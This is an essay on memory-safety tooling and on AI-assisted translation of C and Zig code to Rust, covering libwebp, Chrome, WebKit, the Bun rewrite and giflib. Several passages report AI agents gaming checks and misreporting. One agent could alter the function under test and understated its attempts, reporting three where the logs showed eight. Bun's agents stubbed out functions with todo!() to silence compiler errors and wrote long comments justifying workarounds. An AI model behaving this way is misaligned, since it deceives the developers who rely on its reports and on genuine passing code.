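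In 2023 attackers used a heap buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, to break into iPhones without the user doing anything. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made this vulnerability "unexploitable forever". The overflow was in code that builds Huffman tables, which a decoder uses to expand compressed data. WebP's *Add fbounds-safety annotations in `huffman_utils.c/.h`* explains that this code is hard to annotate because one pointer moves through a larger block of memory, and stating its limits would have changed a data layout that other code relies on. The change instead marks the pointer as unsafe and relies on a handwritten bounds check.

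When the code passes an unsafe pointer to a checked function, it has to "forge" the bounds by supplying a length that the compiler accepts without checking. An overflow will still stop the program if that length comes from the size of the allocation, but the check can never fail if it comes from the amount the code is about to write. So whether the annotations would stop a similar attack depends partly on lengths that no tool verifies.

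A forged length can easily be slightly wrong. WebP's *Fix -fbounds-safety errors in dec* extends the annotations to the decoder and forges many bounds, including those of a cropped area in the image's transparency data. The pointer starts `crop_left` bytes into the first row of that area, but the forged length covers every row at full width. Suppose the image is 100 bytes wide and 50 rows high, and the crop removes only the first 20 bytes of each row. The pointer then starts at byte 20 and the forged length is 5,000, so the bounds check allows access up to byte 5,020, although the data ends at byte 5,000. The function that receives the pointer should access only the part of each row that the crop keeps, so the error appears harmless today. But if a later mistake made the function read up to 20 bytes past the end of the data, the check would not stop it.

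Most users of libwebp may not get these checks. The library's header of common types, which Skal (2010) originally wrote, defines the annotations to expand to nothing unless the build enables support for `-fbounds-safety`. When the change to the decoder was merged, that option applied only to the decoder and a set of utility functions.

### Safe buffers in Chrome

C++ has containers that store their length, so Apple uses a different rule for it, called Safe Buffers. The compiler rejects arithmetic on raw pointers, and programmers use types such as `span`, which combines a pointer with a length and checks every index. Coughlin puts conversion at over 30,000 lines an hour for modern C++, but at about half the speed of `-fbounds-safety` for C-style C++.

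Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, enforces a similar rule. Chromium's *The Unsafe Buffers Clang plugin* explains that developers can exempt a directory, a file or a single expression, and that a lasting exemption for an expression needs a comment showing why the expression is safe. Google's Gemini does part of the conversion work, using a script that gives it one source file at a time. In Chromium's *Convert to UNSAFE_TODO in media [1/7] Mac and Apple*, a script and Gemini replaced exemptions for whole files with markers on individual expressions, so that the compiler could enforce the rule in the rest of each file.

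An agent could remove the compiler's errors without making the code any safer. If it changes `pointer + index` to `std::next(pointer, index)`, the code compiles, but nothing checks the index. The agent's instructions, Chromium's *LLM Prompt*, forbid this change. They also forbid building a container from two raw pointers, which is unsafe but which the compiler did not yet flag. Chromium's check does not enforce the rule for these constructs, so the rule works only if the agent follows its instructions or a reviewer notices a violation.

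By July 2026, 97% of Chrome's own code compiled without triggering the strict warnings, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Exempted expressions also compile without a warning, so this figure may include code that nobody has converted yet.

The following month, a Chrome update contained 41 security fixes. The critical ones listed in Google's *Security Fixes and Rewards* (2026) include an out-of-bounds write in ANGLE, a graphics library, and use-after-frees in three other components. Chromium's instructions tell the agent not to use the buffer conversion for use-after-frees or data races, because those need a different kind of rule.

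### Use-after-free and other errors that bounds leave open

Bounds annotations state how large a buffer is, but not which function must free it. Suppose a programmer changes the signature of `fill`, from the double-free example, to

```c
static int fill(char *__counted_by(n) buf, size_t n)
```

The annotation is correct, and the function's only write, to `buf[0]`, is within bounds. But if `n` is 1, 2 or 3, both functions still free the buffer. libwebp's change log lists a fix for the same kind of error, a double free in the error path of `FrameToFullCanvas`.

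WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, has an enforced rule for some of these errors. Many of its objects keep a reference count, like the one in `release`. The danger comes when a function holds a raw pointer, which the count does not include:

```cpp
Resource *r = container->resource.get();
update();        // may release the last counted reference
r->use();        // r may now point to freed memory
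```

The checker rejects the first line even if `update` never releases the object. To pass the check, the programmer declares `r` as a `RefPtr<Resource>`, which adds one to the reference count for as long as `r` exists. The checker is part of the Clang Static Analyzer, which is otherwise a bug-finding tool, but this checker enforces its rule as Rust's borrow checker does. Apple has applied it to millions of lines of code.

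Code without reference counts gets weaker protection. Apple's allocators keep different types of data in separate areas of memory, so a stale pointer is more likely to point to another object of the same type. That makes an attack harder, but the program still uses freed memory. Chrome's MiraclePtr prevents a freed block from being reused while protected pointers to it remain. Google is extending it to more graphics libraries and hopes to cover up to 90% of use-after-frees on the main thread of Chrome's graphics process.

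A project can combine bounds annotations with allocators that guard against use-after-free. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) found that Checked C's bounds checks kept working alongside two such allocators, MarkUs and FFMalloc, but were incompatible with HWASAN, a sanitizer that tags memory to detect misuse.

Coughlin's talk divides memory safety into five areas, in which Apple's tools achieve very different amounts:

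| Area | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Enforced with `-fbounds-safety` | Enforced with Safe Buffers |
| Use after free | Allocators limit the damage | Enforced for reference-counted objects in WebKit, otherwise allocators limit the damage |
| Uninitialised variables | Compiler sets them to zero | Compiler sets them to zero |
| Wrong type conversions | No workable approach | Enforced in WebKit |
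| Data races | No strong approach | No strong approach |

Annotations can also describe ownership, which would cover the double free in `fill`. In CN, a tool for checking C, a programmer states which memory a function takes over and which it gives back. An annotation for `fill` would have to state that the function gives the buffer back only if it succeeds. `handle` frees the buffer whether or not `fill` succeeds, so it would break that contract whenever `n` is below 4.

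*CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026) used OpenAI models to write CN annotations for 31 C functions, most of them under 50 lines. CN can try to prove that a function meets its annotation, but Byrnes and Dodds used only its tests, so success meant that none of the 100 generated cases per function failed. The best model, o3, succeeded on 30 functions, 28 of them at the first attempt. Byrnes and Dodds inspected all of o3's annotations by hand and found none that were wrong. All the models also refused to annotate three functions that contained deliberate double frees and use-after-frees.

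In CNnotator, the model proposes an annotation and an ordinary program inserts it into the code. Byrnes and Dodds rebuilt the tool with the coding agent Claude Code in less than a day instead of several weeks, and the new version seemed to work about as well. But the agent could edit any file, so it could change the function under test instead of reporting that it had no valid annotation. In one case, it also reported three attempts when the logs recorded eight. Limiting an agent to annotations seems sensible in other projects too, because reviewers then don't have to look for changes to the code itself.

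None of these annotations deals with data races. Clang has an optional warning about missing locks, but Coughlin says it does not eliminate data races as a class, and recommends a language with built-in thread safety, such as Swift. Coughlin also thinks C and C++ cannot become fully memory safe.

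## Bun: a million lines of Rust written by agents

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its developers replaced 535,496 lines of Zig with Rust written by AI agents. Zig, like C, requires the programmer to release memory, so the old version of Bun gives some idea of how well sanitizers, fuzzing and tests can catch memory errors in such a language. The Rust version shows how agents work when a compiler enforces Rust's rules.

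Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the rewrite, works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of it. He discloses this at the start of *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Andrew Kelley, a prominent critic of the rewrite, leads the Zig project.

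### Errors the old checks had missed

According to Sumner, Bun's developers added AddressSanitizer support to the Zig compiler and ran their test suite with it on every commit. They also fuzzed Bun around the clock, had many tests for memory leaks, and kept Zig's run-time safety checks on in the Windows builds. Even so, a sample of 13 bugs fixed in version 1.3.14, the last version written in Zig, includes four use-after-frees, two out-of-bounds accesses, a double free, a data race and five leaks.

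Several of these happened because JavaScript code ran at a point where Bun's code wasn't written to handle it. For example, a program can call `UDPSocket.send()` with an object where Bun needs a number, and Bun then calls the object's `valueOf` function to get one. If Bun has already saved the address of the data to send, and `valueOf` detaches the buffer holding that data, Bun reads memory it should no longer access. AddressSanitizer can catch this only in a run where `valueOf` detaches the buffer in this way.

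Bun's developers sorted 108 bugs in their plan for the rewrite, which is quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, a thread on the Rust users' forum. They estimated that 75 would not compile in a language with a borrow checker, ownership that moves, and destructors, which release a value automatically. About 88 of the bugs were in Zig code. Another 14 or so were in C++ and mostly involved reference cycles or races with the garbage collector, which the developers expect in any language. The figure of 75 is a forecast by people who wanted to justify a rewrite, and some of it depends on how the Rust code is written. The borrow checker cannot analyze what a JavaScript function will do to a buffer, so it can prevent the `UDPSocket` error only if Bun's Rust types keep the buffer in place while Bun uses it.

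### Why Sumner rejected a style guide

Zig has no destructors. A programmer who pins a JavaScript buffer in memory writes something like this:

```zig
const buffer = try pin(value);
defer buffer.unpin();
```

The `defer` line runs when the surrounding block ends. If the programmer forgets it, the buffer stays pinned, and the Zig compiler doesn't report an error. In Rust, a type can define its cleanup once, in a function called `drop`, and the compiler inserts a call to it wherever a value of that type goes out of scope.

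A style guide could have required Zig code to use reference-counted pointers wherever several functions share an object. Sumner calls this a real option, and the team had already started adding such pointers. But the team would have had to enforce the rule through code review, with linters and static analysers catching some violations. He also expected homemade pointers to be more awkward than Rust's, "with none of the guarantees". C++ has destructors and already makes up about 20% of Bun, but he thought reviewers would still have to enforce its rules.

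Apple's checker for WebKit enforces a rule of this kind across millions of lines of C++, so dismissing C++ on these grounds is a little hasty. But Bun's team would have had to build or adopt such a checker and convert the code to satisfy it, whereas the Rust compiler already existed.

### How the agents translated the code

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote a porting guide from this. Agents then traced how the program used each field of every data structure and proposed how long the data that field referred to should last. Two other agents reviewed each proposal.

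The result was a table of lifetimes with 2,253 rows, according to *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis that itself relied on AI agents. Each row classified one pointer, for example as borrowed from the JavaScript engine, and cited evidence for the choice. An agent translating a file received the rows for that file. The table therefore showed who has to release what, which the C code of `fill` and `handle` does not show.

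After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each Rust file, two reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers were also Claude, but they worked in separate context windows, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to find ways the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute. In an early attempt, agents sharing a copy of the repository ran git commands that disturbed one another's work, so Sumner had the agents' instructions changed to forbid those commands. The instructions also forbade running the compiler or anything else slow. None of the code worked yet when the agents finished writing it.

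The next step was to make the Rust code compile. The developers wanted it split into about 100 packages, and once agents had resolved the circular dependencies between them, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Compiler errors make a good work list for agents because each one gives a location and a reason. A script grouped the errors by package and file and divided them among the agents, again with two reviewers for each set of fixes.

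The last step was to run Bun's test suite, which makes over a million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had the Zig one. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code on May 14, 11 days after the start, when all tests passed on all six platforms. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, not counting Sumner's own time or any work after the merge. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

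Sumner writes that no tests were deleted or skipped, but michaellady lists several changes to tests in the final 48 hours. One was to a test that feeds Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expects an error. The Rust version used less stack space, so it parsed the file and failed the test. Changing that test was reasonable, but a team that changes its tests during a port has to make sure that each change is harmless.

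### Empty functions and an early release

Agents found a quick way to reduce the number of compiler errors. Told to get all the packages to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name and types but do none of the work. In Rust a stub can be as short as this:

```rust
fn parse_header(input: &[u8]) -> Header {
    todo!()
}
```

The compiler accepts `todo!()` in place of a result of any type, and the program stops if it reaches that line. A stub like this is memory safe. Agents also began to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within hours the stubs and comments stopped appearing. By the time of the merge, michaellady found none of the `todo!` markers that agents had used for postponed work.

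A reviewing agent also caught a memory error that the compiler had accepted. When Bun starts another process, it may need to close a pipe, a channel for passing data between the two. On Windows it does this through libuv, a C library for input and output. Simplified, the agent's code was:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);  // libuv keeps the address
}                               // Rust releases pipe here
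```

The variable `pipe` owns a block of memory. Calling `close` gives libuv the block's address, but libuv waits until its next round of work to finish closing the pipe and call `on_pipe_close`, which frees the block. By then Rust has already freed it, because `pipe` went out of scope at the closing brace. So libuv uses freed memory, and the callback then frees the block again.

Zig does not release `pipe` automatically, so a line-for-line translation of correct Zig can produce this error in Rust. Rust's automatic release, which prevents forgotten releases, freed the block too soon here. The compiler could not detect the error because the signature of `close` only borrows `pipe`, and the compiler has no information about what the C library keeps. The fix was to call `Box::leak(pipe)`, which stops Rust from releasing the block automatically, but the next caller of `close` could make the same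 mistake. If `close` took ownership of the block instead, the compiler would stop every caller from releasing it too soon.

This catch supports using a second session of the same model as a reviewer, at least when it has separate instructions and doesn't see the first session's reasoning. Sumner gives three examples of errors that reviewers caught but doesn't say how many they missed, so their success rate is unknown.

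### Bugs fixed and bugs added

In July, Sumner reported that the Rust version fixed 128 bugs found in version 1.3.14, ranging from crashes and leaks to help text in the wrong colour. One bug leaked about 3 MB on each call to `Bun.build()`. After 2,000 builds of a small project, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The team had earlier tried to fix this leak in Zig but never merged the change, because without automatic memory release they were less confident that it was correct.

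The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so Zig always evaluates its argument. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds. One assertion contained a call that added a file to the list for hot reloading, which updates a web page when its source changes. Without that call, reloading broke for some projects in release builds. Testing only debug builds would have missed the bug.

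Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps a list of long file names, divided into blocks, and an agent had set the block size to 64 with a comment that a later phase would supply the real number. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Those projects then hit an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where the limit was so high that hardly anyone could have reached it. Rust's bounds check, which the old macOS and Linux builds lacked, stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of the list.

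The 128 and the 19 don't measure the effect of Rust alone. While finishing the port, the developers also improved their leak detection, ran 11 rounds of AI security review and started fuzzing every parser around the clock, which led to about 15 further fixes. Some of these efforts would have found bugs in the Zig code too.

### PathString

Within days of the merge, somebody reported on GitHub that safe Rust code in Bun could reach freed memory. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks*, an AI-generated summary of the report, describes the fault. It was in `PathString`, a type that stores the address and length of a file path. This simplified version has the same flaw:

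```rust
pub struct PathString { ptr: *const u8, len: usize }

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(bytes: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { ptr: bytes.as_ptr(), len: bytes.len() }
    }
    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
    }
}
```

And this code, which contains no unsafe block, triggers it:

```rust
let bytes = b"/tmp/a".to_vec().into_boxed_slice();
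let path = PathString::init(&bytes);
drop(bytes);
let s = path.slice();
```

1. The first line allocates a block for the text `/tmp/a`, which `bytes` owns.
2. `init` borrows the block and copies its address into `path`. Nothing in the type `PathString` records that it depends on `bytes`, so for the borrow checker the borrow ends when `init` returns.
3. `drop(bytes)` frees the block. The compiler allows this, since it sees no remaining borrow.
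4. `slice` turns the stored address back into a reference. Its signature ties that reference to `path`, which still exists, so the compiler accepts this too. But `s` now refers to freed memory.

`PathString` is therefore unsound. The same code would be ordinary in Zig, where the programmer always has to know how long the text lasts. But the agent gave the type a safe interface, which in Rust means that callers shouldn't need to know this. Miri reports the error if a test runs these four lines. The report shows that a safe caller could trigger the fault, but not that any existing code in Bun did.

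A proposed repair marked `init` as unsafe, according to Abhay's KB's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Every caller then has to write an unsafe block and take responsibility for the text outliving the path. The misuse remains possible, but a reviewer can search for it. A stronger repair puts the dependency into the type:

```rust
pub fn init(bytes: &'a [u8]) -> PathString<'a>
```

The label `'a` means that the path cannot outlive the bytes, so the compiler would reject the example at `drop(bytes)`.

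In *picohttp*, a change proposed the following week, Sumner applied this method to a type for web request headers that had the same fault. The number of uses of `unsafe` in the affected files rose from 406 to 436, because code that deliberately keeps headers longer than the compiler can verify is safe now has to mark where it does so. The count rose even though safe code could now cause fewer errors, so the number of unsafe blocks alone is a poor measure of progress. An automated reviewer noted that a safe function called `build_request` still returned a request whose type marked it as valid forever, although it pointed into a buffer with a limited life. Sumner replied that this problem predated the change and needed separate work.

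A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, largely because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries. The first of its eight proposed steps was to repair safe functions that were "wrong today". In July Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, which he rounds to 4%. Most blocks are one line long.

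The other 96% may still contain memory errors. In the `PathString` example, only one line is unsafe, but the program misuses memory because of what a safe caller does elsewhere. Sumner mentions in another change that Bun's build rejects any unsafe block without a comment explaining why it is safe. This helps reviewers, but the build checks only that the comment exists.

### A rule that Zig pointers do not have

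The port also created undefined behaviour in code that had been correct in Zig. Consider a method that handles a network connection:

```rust
fn read_all(&mut self) {
    while self.open {
        run_callback();   // JavaScript may close the connection
    }
}
```

In Rust, `&mut self` lets the compiler assume that nothing else will access the connection while the method uses it, so the compiler may read `self.open` only once, before the loop. If it does, and the JavaScript callback closes the connection through another pointer, the loop continues with the old value and works on a closed connection. An ordinary Zig pointer doesn't allow that assumption, so the Zig compiler would read the field again on each iteration.

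Agents searched Bun's code for this pattern before the merge. michaellady reports that they found 277 candidates, of which 73 remained after a review, and then examined the machine code that the compiler produced. The machine code was wrong in 23 cases. It happened to be correct in 46 others, but a future compiler version could break it.

Bun generates the code that connects JavaScript calls to Rust methods. To address the cause and not just the 23 sites, the developers changed the generator so that, by default, these methods receive a shared reference, which does not promise exclusive access. However, when michaellady checked the code two days after the merge, `handle_reading`, one of four similar methods on the audit's list, still lacked the fix.

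This search went well beyond an ordinary test suite, and it is the best evidence in the Bun case that the agents worked carefully. It also shows that a faithful translation was not enough, because code that performs the same steps in the same order can break a rule that only Rust has.

Agents' repairs needed checking as well. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a changelog of the project, reports that the developers patched 36 security problems that an attacker could reach in the week of the merge. Some may have come from the Zig version. michaellady adds that the developers dropped three automatically applied fixes because they were faulty. One was meant to stop a leak but introduced a use-after-free, and another did not close the hole it was written for.

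### Kelley's objections

The day after Sumner's account appeared, Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, disputed that the choice was between a style guide and a stricter language. Kelley argues that projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, as TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, has done. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) makes a more limited version of this point. The team could have restructured the Zig code aggressively, and nobody knows whether that would have cost less than the rewrite. Zig also has tools that help, such as a debugging allocator that reports double frees and leaks.

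TigerBeetle shows that a team can write reliable software in Zig, but Bun has to combine manually managed memory with a garbage-collected language, and Sumner thinks no language is really designed for that. A compiler could also save the team the effort of finding, one at a time, the places where code forgets to release memory. According to the rewrite plan, one in three changes the team shipped fixed a missing release on an error path.

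Kelley's next objection is harder to answer. The case for merging a million lines depends on the test suite catching the agents' mistakes, but the same suite had missed the bugs that Sumner complained about in the Zig version. One possible reply, based on Sumner's account, is that this time the tests had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig one. A suite can be good at detecting wrong results and still miss a use-after-free that occurs only with an unusual callback. Sumner relied on the compiler and the reviewing agents to catch errors of that kind. However, the 19 regressions are evidence that the suite missed some wrong results too, and `PathString` got past the tests, the compiler and the reviewers.

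Kelley also calls the code unreviewed. Agents reviewed every change twice, and Sumner says he read much of the Rust next to the original Zig and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. But no person could have read a million new lines in 11 days, and michaellady found no approval from a human reviewer on the merged change. Whether this counts as review depends on how reliable the reviewing agents are, which nobody has measured.

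The two accounts conflict on whether Bun's developers fuzzed the Zig version. Sumner writes that they fuzzed it continuously, while Kelley says they told the Zig team in calls that they were not fuzzing anything. Both could be true of different periods. If Kelley is right about most of Bun's history, the errors in the Zig version are weaker evidence against fuzzing than they appear.

Kelley's objections to the other benefits Sumner claims for Rust are stronger. Much of the reduction in the program's size came from work the team could have done in Zig. They could also have used Zig with the optimisation across language boundaries that Sumner credits for part of the extra speed. Kelley also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile, which Sumner does not report. Zig's own compiler, at about 600,000 lines, builds from scratch in 16 seconds. Build time also matters when agents write the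 code, since Sumner had to keep them from running the Rust compiler while they wrote.

For all these criticisms, Kelley accepts that the port succeeded, and admits to having doubted that the technology was ready for it.

### Since version 1.4

Millions of people were running the Rust version before its stable release. Claude Code had used it since June 17, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that the installed program contained the names of Rust source files. Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the switch. The cloud company Prisma also put the Rust version into production, after tests in which the old version leaked memory and a pool of database connections stopped working when a server resumed from standby. The pool failed because Bun counted dead connections as live, a logic error that the borrow checker would not have prevented.

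Version 1.4 came out on August 20, 2026, about six weeks later than Sumner had first announced. Shortly before the release, Piirainen criticised the delays and the project's dependence on automation in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. In the previous month an automated account had made 15,800 commits, compared with 790 by Sumner, and over 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. At that rate people can examine only a small part of the code that is added.

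*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release fixes over 2,900 issues, passes 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests and halves the processor time that Claude Code uses. These figures do not isolate the effect of Rust, because they cover all changes since version 1.3.0 and the announcement attributes the savings in processor time largely to changes in memory allocation and garbage collection. Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calls the result reliable and thinks it undersells the achievement to say that the agents merely had an old version to compare against. He thinks AI can refine very complex software until it works if people build a system to verify it.

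*Bun v1.4.2*, dylan (2026), describes bugs fixed in September that give some idea of the kinds that remain. Version 1.4.1 had introduced a leak in which a timer could keep a large object in memory for an hour. Rust allows this because the program still held a valid reference to the object. A damaged package list could make `bun install` stop with an index-out-of-range error. Without bounds checks, it might have read past the end of the data. Two rare crashes probably came from JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine that the rewrite left in place.

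Another of these bugs closely resembles the double free in `fill` and `handle`. On Linux, if Bun failed to register an open file for notifications, it closed the file twice. Programs refer to an open file by a number, which the operating system can reuse once the file is closed, so the second close could close an unrelated file. Rust's standard library has a type that owns such a number and closes the file exactly once, but the compiler can enforce this only where the code uses that type instead of the bare number.

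## giflib: translating a C library and comparing the two versions

Bun's developers relied on a test suite, which covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test. When Google's security team replaced giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, it could also use the old library as a reference by giving any file to both versions and comparing the results.

### How Google replaced the library

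Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the giflib rewrite as a way to reduce memory safety vulnerabilities. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, describes how two engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave Gemini about 3,000 lines of C and asked for the equivalent Rust. They kept the old function names so that existing C programs could call the new version. On the GIFLIB home page, the maintainers ask people not to redesign the library because "applications beyond counting would break".

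In Gemini's first version, the engineers had to correct which part of the program owned a block of memory and how long references to it could last, especially where Rust and C exchange pointers. Gemini then revised the code repeatedly while the engineers compared the translation's behaviour with the original's.

The two versions produced bit-for-bit identical results on over 30 million real GIF files. The engineers also fuzzed both for six days, or 200 million runs, and found two faults in the C library: an unusual case that its decompressor handled wrongly, and an out-of-bounds write introduced by an earlier patch. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write as CVE-2026-26740, but by then Google's production systems used the Rust version. The engineers do not report how many differences came from Gemini's own mistakes, which would be a better measure of how well it translated.

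The Rust version is about as fast as the C one, and Google has published it as giflib-rs. Google also stopped running the decoder in a sandbox, which shortened the slowest requests. But a sandbox limits what an attacker can do after taking over a process, and it also contains the damage from mistakes in unsafe code. giflib-rs must have some unsafe code, because it receives raw pointers from C. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) gives no figure for how much, and concludes that such translations still need human oversight.

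### Differential fuzzing

Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes. Differential fuzzing gives the same generated input to two programs and also treats any difference between their results as a failure. Asymmetric Research's *Finding Fractures* describes using it on two programs that validate transactions for the Solana cryptocurrency, which have to agree with each other. For an image decoder, the test itself can be very short:

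```rust
fuzz_target!(|data: &[u8]| {
    let old = decode_with_c(data);
    let new = decode_with_rust(data);
    assert_eq!(old, new);
});
```

A typical fuzzer then works like this:

1. It takes a GIF from its collection and alters it, for example by changing a few bytes or cutting the file short.
2. It passes the altered file to both decoders, and the test compares the image sizes, pixels and error codes they return.
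3. If the results agree and the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds the file to its collection.
4. If the results differ or a decoder crashes, the fuzzer saves the file, and an engineer or a model works out which version is wrong.
5. If the translation is wrong, the model revises it and the test runs again, beginning with the saved file.

Comparing results can miss a memory error that leaves the picture unchanged. *Using cargo-fuzz to Transfer Code Review of Simple Safe Code* describes a test for a text-encoding library that compares each complex function with a simple, safe version, which a person can review more easily. To catch memory errors that the comparison misses, the test also fails if AddressSanitizer reports a bad access.

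### What agreement shows

Suppose the two decoders differ on a fraction p of all GIFs. The chance of seeing no difference in n randomly chosen files is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. For 30 million files, that value of p is one in ten million. If Google's files were a random sample of the GIFs it handles, its users would hardly ever notice a difference.

Attackers choose their files deliberately, though, so the fuzzing results matter more for security. Even 200 million runs are few compared with the number of possible files. If an error appears only when a four-byte field has one particular value, that many random guesses would have less than a 5% chance of finding it. Fuzzers often do better than random guessing because they build on files that reached new code.

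Heavily fuzzed software can still have errors that fuzzing misses. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google runs regularly on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and a system based on a language model found 45, with an overlap of only 25%. In separate experiments the overlap was closer to 60%, but even then each tool found many that the other would miss.

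*RustAssure* (2025) describes a method that runs a C function and its Rust translation on symbols instead of sample inputs, as KLEE does, and compares the resulting formulas. If the C function returns `x + x` and the translation returns `2 * x`, the formulas match for every `x` that doesn't overflow. When results differ, the programmer can see which ones differ and how. Long loops and complicated data structures are generally difficult for symbolic methods, so this approach is more practical for single functions than for a whole image decoder.

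Neither method shows that the C library's behaviour was correct. A faithful translation keeps the library's logic errors, and if both decoders draw a frame one pixel too far to the left, every comparison passes. The decompressor fault in giflib was presumably found because the Rust version handled that case differently.

The translation can't copy the old behaviour where that behaviour was a memory error, so somebody has to decide what it should do instead. Suppose a GIF declares an image of four pixels, but its compressed data expands to five. A C decoder without a bounds check writes the fifth pixel past the end of its buffer and returns a picture that looks correct. The Rust decoder could reject the file, ignore the extra pixel or let a bounds check stop the program. Rejecting the file is tidy, but it may stop some users from opening damaged GIFs that had always displayed properly.

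### Agents that translate whole programs

In *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, Schesch (Amazon) and Ernst (University of Washington) tested a more automatic version of this process. Their agent sees all of a project's C files and decides how to restructure them in Rust. For large projects, it divides the work among other agents.

In a second pass, the agent loads both versions of the library, calls the same functions with the same inputs and corrects any mismatch, starting with the lowest-level functions. Its instructions are to reproduce the C program's bugs exactly.

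The agent was compared with other systems on three benchmarks. The table lists `sphincs_plus` separately. This cryptography project supplies 128 of the 338 test cases in a benchmark from TRACTOR, a US military research programme on translating C to Rust.

| Benchmark | Agent passed | Comparison | Unsafe lines in the agent's Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUST-Bench | 86 of 95 projects | GPT-5 with test repair: 70 of 100 | 2% |
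| SmartC2Rust's 21 programs | 95% of tests | SmartC2Rust: 100% | None |
| TRACTOR, `sphincs_plus` | 80 of 128 cases | C2Rust: 0 | 14% |
| TRACTOR, all other cases | 197 of 210 cases | C2Rust: 204 | About half |

The agent's clearest lead is on CRUST-Bench, where it would still score 86% if the five excluded projects counted as failures. Schesch and Ernst don't name the model behind their agent, so a stronger model may explain part of this lead. The agent also had access to the benchmark's tests. When it had to write its own, 80 of the 95 projects passed, and the rest failed even though the agent had made its own comparisons with the C code.

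SmartC2Rust translates one function at a time. It first sets the types each function accepts and returns, then asks a model to translate the functions and assembles the results. If the program fails to compile or fails a test, the model receives the error and tries again. Its translations passed every test on its own benchmark and contained only eight unsafe lines, so giving an agent the whole program is not always better than translating function by function.

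C2Rust converts C line by line into mostly unsafe Rust, using fixed rules instead of a model. It failed every `sphincs_plus` case because the C project declares the function `randombytes` with a return value in some files and without one in others, and C2Rust copied the contradiction. On all the other TRACTOR cases it did slightly better than the agent. A literal translation preserves behaviour well, but it can preserve memory errors too. *C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) starts from C2Rust's output and uses a model to make it safer piece by piece. On SmartC2Rust's benchmark, this reduced the unsafe lines from 1,550 to 871.

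Most of the agent's unsafe code on TRACTOR was there because the benchmark requires libraries that C programs can call, a requirement that also applies to giflib-rs. On CRUST-Bench, which doesn't have this requirement, the share was only 2%. A team that translates one library inside a C program should therefore expect more unsafe code than a team that translates the whole program.

Schesch and Ernst had not tried their agent on projects of more than 10,000 lines. Google has since used agents on a much larger target, Zircon, the kernel of its Fuchsia operating system, according to iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The developers in Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* give models less freedom. They use a model for the translation itself but don't let agents control the strategy. People can also finish a model's incomplete translations. In *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*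 (2025), developers needed 4.5 hours on average to complete the system's translations that had failed some tests.

### Ownership rules that C does not record

*log sins of c* makes a more basic objection, that translating C to Rust is "fundamentally ill-formed" as a problem. One difficulty is that Rust requires information that C code may not contain. Consider a function that returns the comment stored in an image:

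```c
char *get_comment(struct image *img);
```

The C declaration is the same whether the caller must free the returned text, the text belongs to the image and is freed with it, or the text sits in a shared buffer that the next call overwrites. In Rust, the function would return a `String` in the first case and a reference tied to `img` in the second. The third case has no direct equivalent in safe Rust.

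An agent can often find the answer in the function's body, its comments or the code that calls it. But for a library, much of the calling code is in other people's programs. Sometimes the code follows no consistent rule. In the double-free example, `fill` and `handle` both act as the buffer's owner after a failure, so a translator has to choose one.

The objection fits Google's experience with giflib, where the engineers had to correct ownership and lifetimes, among other things. But "ill-formed" seems too strong, given how many translated programs pass their tests.

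### New logic errors

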